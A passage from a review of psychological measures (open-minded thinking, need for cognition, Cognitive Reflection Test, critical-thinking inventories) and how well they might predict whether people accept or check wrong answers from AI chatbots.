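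Even agreement with the standard of actively open-minded thinking (AOT) varies with the situation. In *Generality of individual differences in actively open-minded thinking*, Baron and Streicher asked between 108 and 166 people per study about 20 or 32 cases, ranging from a scientist looking for the cause of a disease to a shopper choosing a birthday gift. Participants rated whether the person in each case should look for drawbacks of the favoured option and consider alternatives. Those who favoured such checking in some cases tended to favour it in others, so there seems to be a general trait. But the ordinary AOT scale predicted these answers unevenly. In the first study it did worse for cases in which most people saw little need to check, and in the second study this pattern nearly reversed. A participant in an AI experiment who stands to lose a few pence may well see the task as more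 like choosing a gift than finding the cause of a disease.

### Arguing the other side's case

The situational test still relies on what people say they would do. In *The Ideological Turing Test*, Brand, Brady and Stafford (2025) sought to measure performance instead. The economist Bryan Caplan proposed the ideological Turing test in 2011, adapting Alan Turing's test of whether a machine can pass for a human. A person passes Caplan's test by arguing for an opponent's view well enough to be mistaken for someone who holds it.

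Brand and colleagues recruited 600 people from both sides of three British disputes, over veganism, Covid-19 vaccines and Brexit. Each wrote three reasons that someone on their own side might give and three that an opponent might give. Another 1,200 people rated how much they agreed with these reasons, without knowing which side the writer was on. Ten raters from each side judged each reason. A reason written for the opposing side passed if that side's raters agreed with it at least as much as they agreed, on average, with their own side's reasons.

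About 71% of imitations passed on veganism, around 65% on Brexit and 54% on vaccines, and neither side of any dispute did clearly better than the other. These rates depend heavily on the criterion for passing. Non-vegans were lukewarm even about other non-vegans' reasons for eating animal products, so vegans could pass by writing something that left non-vegan raters neutral. When the researchers counted only ratings of "agree" or "strongly agree", the vegans' pass rate fell to 32%, while the non-vegans' stayed at 71%. The researchers had also removed sarcastic and insulting remarks before rating, which presumably helped some imitations pass.

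People who passed judged their opponents less harshly, but the size of the difference also depends on the criterion for passing. On veganism, 70% of those who passed under the strict criterion rejected the claim that their opponents were immoral, compared with 44% of those who failed. Under the relative criterion, the figures were 58% and 56%. People who often read about the topic, or discussed it with those who disagreed, were no more likely to pass.

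An advantage of this method is that nobody can score well just by claiming to be fair. But it leaves out part of what Baron meant by open-mindedness, because a person can state the other side's arguments perfectly without ever considering that they might be right. Brand and colleagues did not give their participants an AOT scale, so the relation between the two measures is unknown. In an experiment on AI advice, researchers could have people write the best case against the AI's answer. That would show whether they can see the objections, but not whether they would act on them.

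### The bias that the scores do not predict

AOT scores predict performance well on reasoning problems with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known example, people read about Linda, who cares about social justice and has joined anti-nuclear protests. Many judge her more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. In the 2016 battery of rational thinking tests, the 30-item AOT scale correlated with all 20 subtests.

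The exception is myside bias, the tendency to search for and judge evidence in a way that favours what one already wants to believe. Researchers measure it by having people list arguments on both sides of an issue, or rate arguments for and against their own view. People typically produce more arguments for their own side and rate those arguments higher. Stanovich and Toplak review several such studies, including their own, and find that people with high AOT scores show about as much of this bias as people with low scores. In one study that measured the bias both ways, neither measure correlated significantly with AOT or with need for cognition.

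In 2016 Kahan and Corbin found that liberals and conservatives with high AOT scores disagreed more about climate change than those with low scores. That finding has not held up well. A later study found no such pattern, and in the data from Pennycook and colleagues AOT-E was unrelated to Republicans' views on global warming. Of the ten political issues in those data, only capital punishment showed significant correlations with AOT-E in opposite directions for the two parties. High scorers don't seem to be more one-sided in general, but there is no good evidence that they are less one-sided either.

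This is awkward because avoiding myside bias is close to the definition of AOT. Researchers have offered several explanations.

One concerns the strength of the beliefs involved. Stanovich and Toplak imagine a planet where all roses are brown. A visitor would accept this easily, since nobody is attached to the idea that roses can be red. The same visitor would argue with a claim that left-handed people are morally inferior. They call the second kind of belief a conviction, and note that convictions often concern matters that observation can't settle. Figures can show that health care is the second-largest item in the US federal budget, but not that Americans spend too much on it. On this view, an AOT score reflects a tendency to step back from one's first response, and stepping back from a conviction takes far more detachment than solving the Linda problem. The explanation fits the finding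 that AOT does predict resistance to belief bias, in which factual knowledge interferes with logic. (An example is accepting the argument "All living things need water; roses need water; therefore, roses are living things" because its conclusion is true.)

In Baron's explanation, people sincerely endorse the standard in the items and follow it in most areas, but don't always follow it where they are strongly committed. This predicts much the same results as the previous account, and the two are hard to tell apart using the existing studies.

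Myside bias may hardly be a trait at all. People who are very one-sided about one topic are not especially one-sided about others, whereas some topics reliably provoke more bias than others. If the bias depends mostly on the belief, no questionnaire about the person will predict it well. Based on their own results, Brand and colleagues make the related suggestion that open-mindedness may depend on a person's experience with each topic.

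Finally, some myside thinking may not be a mistake. A person with good grounds for a view is right to be more doubtful of a surprising claim against it, and it is hard to say how much extra doubt is too much. The missing correlation would then be less of a problem for the scale, but the score would also be less useful, because Baron's standard is supposed to distinguish reasonable doubt from favouritism towards one's own view.

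Pennycook and colleagues considered the possibility that high scorers deceive others or themselves about their willingness to change their minds. They thought this unlikely, partly because doing well on the reasoning puzzles, which nobody can fake, showed no sign of making people more polarised either.

The type of question therefore matters a great deal in research on AI advice. Most experiments use puzzles or factual questions on which participants have no strong convictions, and AOT scores have a good record of predicting performance on these. But when a chatbot gives bad arguments for something a user already believes, the user has to look for flaws in a welcome conclusion, and the myside studies give little reason to expect high scorers to do this better. Stanovich and Toplak draw a similar lesson for their own field. To learn how people treat evidence on a contested issue, researchers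 have to present evidence against a belief that someone actually holds, not just ask "whether it is good to pay attention to contradictory evidence".

### Overlap with intelligence

Skill at puzzles by itself helps people resist wrong answers, so any link between AOT and intelligence matters too. Erceg, Greenberg and Cobeta (2024), in *Is IQ related to actively open-minded thinking?*, found a correlation of 0.43 between the two among 670 people. They note that other studies report small to medium correlations. Their figure may be on the high side, and it comes from items that differ from those in the usual scales. One item begins "It is important for me to be 'open-minded'", so it is about the respondent, not people in general.

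A correlation of 0.43 means that the two measures share about 18% of their variation, so AOT could predict something that intelligence does not. Several studies suggest that it does. In the 2016 battery, AOT explained additional variation in 17 of the 20 subtests after Stanovich and Toplak controlled for cognitive ability. In their early work, with the same control, it also predicted how well people evaluated arguments.

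A partial correlation shows what such an adjustment does. It estimates how strongly two measures would correlate among people who all had the same score on a third:

partial r = (r₁₂ − r₁₃ × r₂₃) ÷ √[(1 − r₁₃²) × (1 − r₂₃²)]

Suppose that actively open-minded thinking (AOT) correlates at 0.30 with rejecting wrong AI advice, and that intelligence correlates at 0.43 with AOT and at 0.40 with rejecting the advice. The partial correlation between AOT and rejecting the advice, controlling for intelligence, is then 0.15, half the original correlation.

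The adjustment depends on how reliably ability is measured. If the researchers used a short test with a reliability of 0.64, both of its correlations would shrink by a fifth, and the partial correlation would come out at 0.21. Part of the effect of intelligence would then look like an effect of AOT. This is a concern with some of the published evidence. Pennycook and colleagues found that AOT-E still predicted every belief they measured after they controlled for the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of three puzzles. But the test had a reliability of 0.64, and its scores hardly differed among most participants, who solved half a puzzle on average, with 70% solving none.

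Erceg and colleagues addressed this problem with a statistical model that separates each trait from measurement error. With cognitive reflection in the model, their situational test still predicted conspiracy beliefs and overconfidence, but its link to spotting false headlines narrowly missed significance. Cognitive reflection is only one part of ability, but this is better evidence that AOT involves more than skill at puzzles. How much AOT adds beyond ability in experiments on AI advice depends on whether and how well the researchers measured ability in the same participants (see "How a trait score enters the analysis").

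### Scepticism and trust

In all three studies by Pennycook and colleagues, people with higher AOT scores trusted scientists more and the government less. This suggests that the scores don't simply reflect general suspicion or belief in official sources, either of which would make them a poor measure of resistance to a wrong adviser.

In *Trust and Contested Beliefs* (2025), Stanovich and Toplak gave 682 participants their 13-item AOT scale. High scorers were slightly less inclined to believe that hidden forces control events (a correlation of −0.26) or to accept government claims uncritically (−0.19). Participants also judged old conspiracy claims, some true and some false. The researchers used these judgments to calculate d′, the measure of discrimination described earlier. The table shows how several traits correlated with d′.

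| Trait | Belief in false conspiracies | Belief in true conspiracies | Discrimination (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AOT | −0.38 | 0.04 | 0.36 |
| Liberal ideology | −0.25 | −0.05 | 0.21 |
| Uncritical acceptance of government claims | −0.12 | −0.35 | −0.18 |
| Anti-establishment attitudes | 0.48 | 0.49 | −0.04 |
| Belief in hidden forces | 0.77 | 0.49 | −0.31 |

People with anti-establishment attitudes were more likely to believe both true and false claims, and people who trusted the government were less likely to believe either, especially the true ones. People with high AOT scores rejected more false claims without rejecting more true ones. If this carried over to AI advice, they would follow fewer wrong answers and about as many right ones, as a useful measure of resistance should predict. It might not carry over, because participants judged familiar claims from memory and general knowledge,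 without an adviser.

Liberals score higher on AOT (the correlation was 0.36 in this sample), so Stanovich and Toplak also checked whether the scale simply measures liberalism. They chose nine doubtful statements that would appeal to liberals, such as the claim that Trump's campaign staged the July 2024 attempt to assassinate him. Liberals agreed more with all nine. High AOT scorers were significantly less likely to agree with five, and no more likely to agree with the other four. Stanovich and Toplak left out statements that appeal to conservatives, because high scorers might reject those for political reasons as well as for lack of evidence. The test does depend on the researchers' view of what is doubtful, and some of the statements are vague enough to defend. They cite queries to AI chatbots as evidence that one statement, about how many white Americans descend from slave owners, is exaggerated.

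A tendency to agree with whatever one reads could explain some of these results. People with this tendency would endorse false conspiracies, hidden forces and government claims alike. They would also get low AOT scores, because eight of the 13 items are reverse-scored. A person who strongly agrees with all 13 averages 2.9, below the scale's midpoint of 3.5. This can't be the whole explanation, because the same tendency should also have increased anti-establishment attitudes and belief in true conspiracies, and AOT was unrelated to both. It could be a bigger problem in an experiment on AI advice. A participant who agrees with every statement on a questionnaire may well accept every answer from a chatbot too, and a low AOT score would then predict overreliance for a reason that has little to do with open-mindedness.

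## Need for cognition and the Cognitive Reflection Test

Researchers studying AI advice use two older instruments more often than the AOT scales. On the need-for-cognition (NFC) scale, people rate how much they enjoy hard thinking. On the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT), they solve a few puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. The two scores correlate only weakly, and psychologists still disagree about what each measures.

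### The need-for-cognition scale

The social psychologists John Cacioppo and Richard Petty published the Need for Cognition Scale in 1982. According to *The Very Efficient Assessment of Need for Cognition* (Lins de Holanda Coelho, Hanel and Wolf, 2018), they began with 45 statements and kept the 34 that best separated university teachers, whom they expected to enjoy thinking, from assembly-line workers, whom they expected to enjoy it less. The two groups also differ in schooling, so this method may have favoured statements that educated people find easy to agree with. In 1984 Cacioppo, Petty and Chuan Feng Kao cut the scale to 18 items. Scores on the two versions correlated at 0.95, and the shorter one became the standard.

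Respondents rate how well each statement describes them, usually from 1 to 5. Nine statements are forward-scored, such as "I would prefer complex to simple problems" and "I prefer my life to be filled with puzzles that I must solve." The other nine are reverse-scored, including "Thinking is not my idea of fun" and "I only think as hard as I have to."

All 18 need-for-cognition items are about the respondent, whereas most AOT items are about how people in general should think. They also cover how much someone thinks but not how fairly, so a person who spends every evening working out new defences of an old opinion could answer honestly and score very high.

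### Judging arguments and judging cues

Researchers expected need for cognition (NFC) to affect how people use advice because of the elaboration likelihood model, Petty and Cacioppo's theory of persuasion. It holds that people who are willing and able to think about a message are swayed by the quality of its arguments, while others rely on cues that take little effort to judge. *Yes, I Can*, a study of NFC and performance on mental tasks, gives the example of trusting a source because of its status instead of examining what it says.

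Researchers test the theory by giving some people strong arguments for a proposal and others weak arguments for the same proposal. Argument strength should make more difference to people high in NFC. In the terms used earlier for AI advice, the theory predicts that these people discriminate better, not that they are generally reluctant to accept what others say.

A chatbot's reply usually contains both arguments and cues, because it gives reasons in polished, confident prose. If the theory carries over, people high in NFC should accept sound explanations and reject flawed ones, provided they can spot the flaws. When a chatbot gives a plausible rationale for a wrong answer, someone who reads it closely and misses the error might end up more convinced than someone who skims it. When the chatbot gives only an answer, there is no argument to judge, so the user has to work on the problem itself.

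According to the encyclopedia entry *Need for Cognition*, people with low scores can think as much and as well as high scorers when the situation strongly calls for it, and high scorers may not exert themselves when it calls for little thought. The trait should therefore matter less in a task that forces everyone to think, or in one so dull that nobody makes an effort.

### Forward and reversed items

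A single total score makes most sense if the 18 items of the need for cognition scale measure one thing. Schroeders and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Short-Scale Construction Using Meta-Analytic Ant Colony Optimization* by pooling 87 samples with 90,215 people. A one-factor model did not fit well. The forward items formed one factor and the reversed items another, and the two factors correlated at 0.59.

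That pattern could mean that enjoying thought and disliking it are partly separate traits, or that people respond differently to the two kinds of wording. Zhang, Noor and Savalei (2016), in *Examining the Effect of Reverse Worded Items on the Factor Structure*, randomly assigned 1,266 Canadian students to the original scale, a version with only forward items, or one of two versions with only reversed items. A one-factor model fitted reasonably well when all the items ran in the same direction, but not when the scale mixed the two, as the original does. This makes wording the more likely explanation, because the researchers changed the items' content as little as they could.

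Schroeders and colleagues prefer a model in which each person's answers reflect both the trait being measured and a general tendency to agree with statements. They chose it partly for its simplicity, since several other models that account for how the statements are worded fitted about equally well.

Researchers may still have reason to keep the reversed items, which prevent people who agree with everything from getting the highest score. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the version with no reversed items had an alpha of 0.95, against 0.88 for the original, but some of that extra consistency may come from people agreeing with every item.

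### Links with ability and effort

NFC overlaps only slightly with intelligence. In *The Relationship of Need for Cognition and Typical Intellectual Engagement with Intelligence*, a meta-analysis of decades of studies, Schweitzer, Lindenberg and colleagues (2025) found that NFC correlated at 0.19 with fluid intelligence (reasoning about new problems) and at 0.24 with crystallised intelligence (accumulated knowledge). These correlations correspond to about 4% and 6% of shared variation. Intelligence alone is therefore unlikely to explain a link between NFC and resistance to wrong advice. The weak correlations also mean that many people who enjoy thinking are no better than average at it.

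The score's relation to actual effort is about as weak. In *Is it cognitive effort you measure?*, Mækelæ, Klevjer and colleagues (2023) compared the 18-item scale with three behavioural measures in six studies with 663 people:

- In an effort-discounting task, people chose between an easy memory task for a small payment and a harder one for $2. The researchers adjusted the small payment until the two offers were equally attractive. People high in NFC needed less extra money to take on the harder task (a correlation of 0.17).
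- In a battery of reasoning problems, including some from the CRT, high scorers gave more right answers (0.18).
- In a demand-selection task, people repeatedly picked one of two coloured balls. One ball made them switch between two rules far more often, though nobody told them so. NFC did not significantly predict how often they avoided that ball (0.09).

The three behavioural measures hardly correlated with one another, so the low figures may be due more to the tasks than to the questionnaire. Willingness to make an effort may also depend largely on what the effort is for. In either case, a general score for enjoying thought is unlikely to strongly predict how hard someone will work to check a chatbot's answer to a particular puzzle.

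### From 18 items to three

The 18-item scale takes most people a minute or two. Lins de Holanda Coelho and colleagues developed a six-item form from the answers of 821 Americans and 476 Britons, keeping the items that best distinguished high scorers from low scorers. They then tested it on another 299 Britons. The table compares the six-item form with two shorter forms. The last column gives the average score, on a scale of 1 to 5, of someone who answers 5 to every statement.

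| Form | Items | Reversed items | Alpha | Mean time to complete | Score of someone who always answers 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 18 | 9 | 0.94 (US), 0.91 (UK) | 115 seconds | 3.0 |
| Lins de Holanda Coelho and colleagues | 6 | 2 | 0.90 (US), 0.86 (UK) | 43 seconds | 3.7 |
| Wolczynski and colleagues | 3 | 0 | 0.88 | Not reported | 5.0 |
| US election surveys | 2 | Different format | 0.58 (UK) | 21 seconds | Different format |

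The six-item form does well by the usual criteria. It correlated with the full 18-item scale at 0.96 in the American sample and 0.93 in the British one. These figures are inflated because the full scale includes the same six items, and correcting for the overlap reduces them to 0.85 and 0.77. Across 20 comparisons with other measures, the correlations of the two forms never differed by more than 0.06. However, Lins de Holanda Coelho and colleagues estimated that the short form saves only about 20 US cents per participant.

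The three-item subset comes from Wolczynski and colleagues. They measured NFC after participants had finished their financial decisions and used it only for exploratory purposes. Participants rated whether they like being responsible for situations that take a lot of thought, prefer complex problems, and enjoy finding new solutions. All three items are also in the six-item form.

Three items can reach an alpha of 0.88 only if they are close to paraphrases. The median correlation between two items in the pooled data of Schroeders and colleagues was 0.29, so the three chosen items are much more alike than most items on the full scale, and they leave out most of what it covers. One dropped item is the statement that it is enough for something to get the job done, and that the respondent does not care how or why it works. Of the 18 items, it probably comes closest to describing someone who accepts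 a chatbot's answer without checking it, and the six-item form also omits it.

The previous section noted that people who agree with everything get low AOT scores, so a link between low AOT and overreliance could reflect a general tendency to agree. On the three NFC items, none of which is reverse-scored, people who agree with every statement instead get the highest possible score. If a few of them also accept every answer from the chatbot, they could hide a real tendency for people who enjoy thinking to resist bad advice, or even make it look like its opposite.

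Five-item NFC scales also vary, so two papers that each report one may have used different questions and a different mix of forward and reversed items. *Cyber behaviour and personality nexus*, a study of online security habits, took five NFC items from a longer inventory of thinking styles. Their alpha was 0.82 in a British sample and 0.70 in an Arab one. To make one reversed item clearer, the researchers changed "little satisfaction" from long, hard thinking to "some satisfaction", which turned it into a forward item.

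Short forms have also missed effects that the full scale finds. Lins de Holanda Coelho and colleagues cite unpublished work by Bakker and Lelkes in which longer versions reliably showed that NFC changes how far people's opinions follow policy cues, while the two-item form did not. They also describe Many Labs 3, a large psychology replication project that used an informal six-item version and failed to find that argument strength matters more to people high in NFC. Other researchers then found the effect with the 18-item scale. They pointed to the short version's low reliability and to other problems with the method, so the scale may not be the only reason for the failure.

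Argument strength is the effect most relevant to AI advice, but Lins de Holanda Coelho and colleagues did not test whether their six-item short form detects it. They compared the form with questionnaires, attitudes and the CRT. A null result from a short form is hard to interpret for this reason, and because short scales reduce statistical power (see "How a trait score enters the analysis").

Tran, El-Haj and colleagues (2026), in *Developing and Validating the Spanish Version of the Large Language Models Dependency Scale*, gave the six-item Need for Cognition (NFC) scale to 386 people in Spain (alpha = 0.87). NFC had little or no association with how dependent people said they were on language models. However, the study included only people who used such a model almost daily or felt significantly dependent on it. Leaving out light users tends to weaken any correlation because it narrows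 the range of dependence. The dependence scale also measures feelings, such as being less confident about decisions without the model, rather than whether people follow wrong answers.

### Puzzles with a tempting answer

Shane Frederick, a researcher on decision-making, introduced the CRT in 2005. It has three puzzles, one of which is roughly, "If five machines need five minutes to make five widgets, how long do 100 machines need to make 100 widgets?"

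The right answer is 5 minutes. Each machine makes one widget in five minutes, so 100 machines working side by side make 100 widgets in the same time. The tempting answer is 100 minutes, because it continues the pattern of equal numbers.

The usual score is the number of right answers, from 0 to 3. This treats all wrong answers alike, but someone who answers "100" has probably followed the first impulse, and someone who answers "20" has resisted it and then made a mistake. Some researchers therefore sort answers into correct, tempting and other. Suppose two people each solve two of four puzzles, and on the other two the first gives the tempting answers while the second gives different wrong answers. Both score 2, but the first avoided the tempting answer only half the time, while the second always avoided it and miscalculated half the time. With three or four puzzles, such percentages are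 very rough for any one person.

The CRT is short, but its scores predict many behaviors. In *The Behavioural Reflection Test*, Weatherhead, Salim and colleagues (2026) list findings that high scorers accept more gambles with good odds, wait longer for larger rewards and show fewer biases in judgment. Mosleh and colleagues (2021) linked people's CRT scores to their Twitter accounts. High scorers shared more links to high-quality news outlets and fewer to misleading ones, even after the researchers accounted for political views and demographics. That study is especially relevant to research on advice because it involves choosing sources rather than solving puzzles.

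### Reflection or arithmetic

To solve the widget puzzle, a person needs to doubt the first answer and work out a rate. Weatherhead and colleagues cite Campitelli and Gerrans (2014), Sinayev and Peters (2015) and Welsh (2022) among those who argue that much of the variation in test scores reflects numerical or other cognitive ability. On this view, a low scorer may have been willing to reflect but unable to do the arithmetic.

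Toplak, West and Stanovich (2011) found that the CRT predicted performance on other reasoning problems even after accounting for standard measures of intelligence. This is good evidence that the test adds something to an intelligence score, but weaker evidence against the numeracy explanation, because many of those problems also involve numbers, such as sample sizes and base rates.

Versions with less arithmetic are a more direct answer to the critics. Thomson and Oppenheimer published the four-item CRT2 in 2016, and Sirota and colleagues published a ten-item verbal version in 2021. The CRT2 correlates with NFC about as well as the original does, and scores on such tests still predict performance on tasks that require people to override a first impression, so arithmetic can't be the whole explanation. General ability may still play a large part, since people still have to understand the questions.

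A further objection is that a right answer doesn't necessarily involve reflection. Mækelæ and colleagues point to studies in which right answers came as quickly as the tempting wrong ones. For some people, the right answer may be the first that comes to mind. A high score would then show that a person reasons well about such problems, not that they habitually stop to check.

### Familiar puzzles

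The original three puzzles are so well known that many participants have already seen them. Thomson and Oppenheimer found in 2016 that people who had seen them before scored higher, and Haigh reported the same that year.

The evidence is mixed on whether familiarity makes the test less valid. Bialek and Pennycook (2018) and Meyer, Zhou and Frederick (2018), both with large samples, found that scores still predicted other measures after repeated exposure. This is plausible because seeing a puzzle again does not reveal its answer, and people who remember the puzzles may also be better at solving them. But Woike (2019) found that a version with changed numbers correlated more strongly than the original items with the measures it should predict.

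Data from Weatherhead and colleagues contain evidence for both sides. They gave 473 British and American adults the CRT2 and four new puzzles collected from online sources. One new puzzle describes a rope ladder hanging over the side of a ship. Its rungs are 20 cm apart, the bottom rung touches the water, and the tide rises 15 cm an hour. People have to say when the water will cover three rungs. The natural response is to start calculating, but the water never covers them because the ship rises with the tide. The table compares the two tests.

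| | CRT2 | New four-item test |
|---|---|---|
| Share who had seen each puzzle | 41% to 75% | 5% to 32% |
| Average score out of 4 | 2.88 | 1.44 |
| Alpha | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| Where it measures best | About one standard deviation below average ability | About one standard deviation above |
| Correlation with NFC | 0.18 | 0.11 |

Participants scored about 0.17 points higher on the CRT2 for each of its four puzzles they had seen before, or about two-thirds of a point higher if they had seen them all. But correcting the scores for this only raised the CRT2's correlation with the new test from 0.364 to 0.368, so familiarity seems to have had little effect on how people ranked.

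The alphas are low for both tests. Four puzzles marked right or wrong cannot produce a very precise score, and the CRT2's alpha was just as low (0.51) when Thomson and Oppenheimer introduced it. Stability over time looks better, with Mækelæ and colleagues citing a correlation of 0.81 between two sittings of the CRT. Each puzzle may therefore reflect something lasting that the others do not, such as whether a person has already solved it.

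When most people in an online sample solve three of the four CRT2 puzzles, the test does little to identify who is above average. An experimenter might then conclude that reflection did not predict resistance to wrong advice, when the test was too easy to distinguish the better half of the participants.

### The Behavioural Reflection Test

Weatherhead and colleagues assembled the new puzzles mainly to help validate a different kind of measure, their Behavioural Reflection Test. People taking it read two scenarios and write at least 150 words, or four sentences, on what they would do and why. They write as if thinking aloud, and no answer counts as right or wrong.

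In one scenario, the reader has paid a non-refundable deposit for a friend's birthday dinner at a restaurant that professional critics had praised. Three hours before the dinner, another friend, who had ignored requests to help plan it, sends screenshots of customer reviews that mention food poisoning. In the other scenario, a doctor prescribes a headache drug with mild side effects, and a popular video by another doctor warns that the drug damages the liver.

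Three language models from different companies coded each text for 28 features, such as which sources the writer planned to consult, and the researchers used the majority coding. They then tested whether scores on the new puzzles predicted 15 outcomes. After correction for multiple tests, five outcomes were significantly related to the score. Four concerned searching for information, and the fifth was expressing worry about the drug.

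The clearest result was that each additional puzzle solved multiplied the odds of planning to phone the restaurant by 1.52. If 13% of people with a given score planned to call, about 18% of those who had solved one more puzzle would plan to. High scorers were also more likely to plan to consult official hygiene records, and to consult regulators or medical journals.

Puzzle scores predicted none of the five decision outcomes, which included accepting the prescription on good grounds with a plan to check and acting on the video's claim without any doubt. For four of these outcomes, the sample was large enough to detect effects smaller than the one for phoning the restaurant. Overall, 71% of participants kept the booking, and half wanted to investigate before starting the drug. The CRT2 predicted none of the 15 outcomes. Familiarity might explain the contrast between the tests, but so might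 their difficulty or content. Only 75 participants had seen none of the CRT2 puzzles.

High scorers may have listed more checks partly because they wrote more. People who solved more puzzles wrote longer answers (a correlation of 0.18), and longer answers named more sources. Nearly a fifth of those who started, 112 people, stopped right after the writing tasks, so the final sample is probably more patient than most. The researchers did not compare the models' coding of the texts with independent human coding, and two passes by the same models agreed on the medication decision only 90% of the time, below the researchers' 95% standard.

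The test has drawbacks as a covariate in an AI experiment. It took a median of 11.8 minutes, compared with under a minute for the six-item NFC form, and it produces several separate outcomes instead of one score. Weatherhead and colleagues argue that prior exposure should matter less because there is no right answer to look up, but they did not test this, and a returning participant could learn what kind of response is coded favourably. Online participants could also have a chatbot write their responses, as they could with the puzzles. However, the test is closer than the puzzles to the behaviour of interest because it records where people would look when two sources disagree.

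### Checking an AI's answer

Most studies find a correlation between NFC and CRT scores of 0.2 to 0.3. Lins de Holanda Coelho and colleagues found 0.26 with their six items and list earlier results from 0.22 to 0.28. Weatherhead and colleagues cite 0.28 from a nationally representative sample of 1,003 adults, although their own results were lower. Noise in the short CRT lowers all these figures. Weatherhead and colleagues' correlation of 0.18 for the CRT2 would correspond to about 0.26 between error-free scores if the NFC scale had a reliability of 0.90.

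Even so, the overlap is small. With a correlation of 0.25 and normally distributed scores, about 58% of people in the upper half on NFC are also in the upper half on the CRT, compared with 50% by chance. Results based on NFC are therefore little evidence about users who are "reflective" in the sense of the CRT, and a null result for one instrument does not contradict a positive result for the other.

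NFC should be most informative about whether people want to do the thinking themselves. In an experiment where they can choose to consult a chatbot, people who like hard puzzles may ask it less often because they enjoy solving them. They would then overrely on it less without having checked any of its answers. When they do ask, the theory predicts that they will examine the chatbot's reasons more closely, but the questionnaire doesn't measure whether they can find the mistake. In the study by Haran and colleagues described earlier, NFC did not even predict how often people looked again at the evidence.

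The CRT measures whether people can get past a tempting wrong answer, at least in small puzzles. The same skill should help when an AI suggests such an answer. Some experiments use CRT puzzles as the questions people answer with AI (see "Asking an AI and following its wrong answers"), so the skill tested and the task are almost the same. High scorers in these experiments may do well because they know the answer rather than because they examine the advice.

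Many chatbot errors, such as an invented court case or a wrong drug dose, differ from CRT puzzles because careful thought alone would not expose them. The user has to look them up. The most relevant finding for such errors is that people who solved more of the new puzzles were more likely to plan to call the restaurant or check official records. However, these were only stated plans, and the people who made them reached much the same decisions as everyone else.

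## Inventories and tests of critical thinking, including those written for AI use

Researchers studying whether people check what an AI tells them often look for a measure of critical thinking, which sounds closer to that behaviour than enjoying puzzles does. They use the term for three quite different measurements: a test with right and wrong answers, people's ratings of how inclined they are to question and check claims in general, and people's reports of what they do when they use AI. Self-ratings predict test results weakly at best, so readers need to know which measurement a study used.

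### Tests with right answers

The Watson-Glaser Critical Thinking Appraisal is the oldest of these tests still in wide use, and many law firms use it to choose recruits. Test-takers read short passages and judge how well inferences follow from them. They also identify unstated assumptions, work out what a set of premises implies, interpret evidence, and rate arguments as strong or weak. In an invented example of an assumption question, a speaker proposes insulating a school's roof to cut its heating bill. The speaker assumes that insulation would reduce the bill, but need not assume that it is the only way to do so.

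The psychologist Diane Halpern built her Critical Thinking Assessment around 25 everyday situations. In one, a magazine reports that teenagers who smoke more get lower grades, and suggests that preventing smoking would improve school results. Test-takers first write whether they support the idea and why, then choose among prepared answers. The written part shows whether they notice on their own that smoking may not cause the low grades. Halpern's five critical-thinking skills are verbal reasoning, argument analysis, hypothesis testing, judging likelihood and uncertainty, and decision making. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) used this list to design prompts that make people examine an AI's plan before accepting its work.

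The total scores on both tests are fairly reliable, with published figures of about 0.8 or higher. Independent studies of the Watson-Glaser, however, have often found lower reliability, especially for its five parts. In 2008 Robert Bernard and colleagues reanalysed published Watson-Glaser results and concluded that researchers should interpret only the total score, because the parts do not measure separate skills. A subscale score alone is therefore not enough to support a claim that people good at "recognising assumptions" resist faulty AI.

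Scores on both tests also partly reflect general ability, as scores on reasoning tests usually do. In 2017 Heather Butler and two colleagues gave people Halpern's test and an intelligence test, and asked which of a list of avoidable misfortunes had happened to them. People with higher scores on either test reported fewer misfortunes. Halpern's test still predicted misfortunes after the researchers accounted for intelligence, so it seems to add something, at least for self-reported life events. In an experiment with an AI, high scorers might simply be better at the task, as with the CRT. Both tests take half an hour or more, longer than many AI experiments last.

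### Inventories of disposition

People who can reason well may not bother to, so psychologists also measure the inclination to think critically. Peter Facione and his colleagues published the California Critical Thinking Disposition Inventory in 1992. Respondents rate their agreement with 75 statements, which form seven scales: truth-seeking, open-mindedness, analyticity, systematicity, confidence in one's own reasoning, inquisitiveness and maturity of judgment. Factor analyses by other researchers, including Kakai in 2003, did not recover these seven scales, so a result for "truth-seeking" alone may reflect a mixture of traits.

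Edward Sosu's Critical Thinking Disposition Scale, from 2013, is much shorter. It has 11 statements, rated from 1 to 5, in two groups. One is about openness to new ideas, and the other is about reflective scepticism, which includes checking sources and going back over experiences to learn from them. In a sample of 376 Americans, the scale's alpha was 0.87, which implies an average correlation between items of about 0.38. Like the need-for-cognition items, these statements are about the respondent.

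Critical-thinking dispositions correlate only weakly with tested skill. In 2000, Facione and his colleagues reported a correlation of about 0.2 between the California inventory and their own skills test in a large sample of nursing students. Both disposition and skill could still matter for reliance on AI, since a user has to decide to check an answer and then check it competently, but a questionnaire score is poor evidence of that competence.

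### A scale written for AI use

General inventories predate chatbots, and their items mostly concern arguments that a reader can inspect. Lau, Low and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use*, argue that AI output differs because it is fluent and often wrong, and because users can't see how the system arrived at it. They started with 90 statements adapted from three existing critical-thinking questionnaires. For example, Sosu's item "I usually check the credibility of the source of information before making judgements" became one about checking the sources of AI-generated information. Experts cut the pool to 30, and 24 students and recent graduates sorted the statements by topic to test whether the wording was clear. A factor analysis of answers from 270 Americans then reduced the remaining 27 to 13.

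The final items form three groups, and respondents rate each item from 1 to 5. The table gives each group's reliability, with alphas from two American samples of 376 and 290 people and retest correlations from 92 and 122 young adults recruited in Singapore.

| Part | Items | Example | Alpha | Retest after one week | Retest after two weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | 5 | "I often check AI content to make sure it is correct and clear" | 0.89, 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
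| Motivation to understand AI | 4 | "I try to understand why the AI makes certain recommendations" | 0.90, 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Reflection on responsible use | 4 | "I sometimes think about how using AI might affect the environment" | 0.80, 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| Whole scale | 13 | | 0.88, 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.65 |

The alphas are high partly because the items within each group are very similar. The four motivation items, with an alpha of 0.90, must correlate with one another at about 0.69 on average, and three of them are about trying to understand how or why an AI produces its answers. A retest correlation of 0.65 after two weeks is low for a supposedly lasting trait, although the young Singaporean participants may differ less from one another than American adults do, which would lower the correlation.

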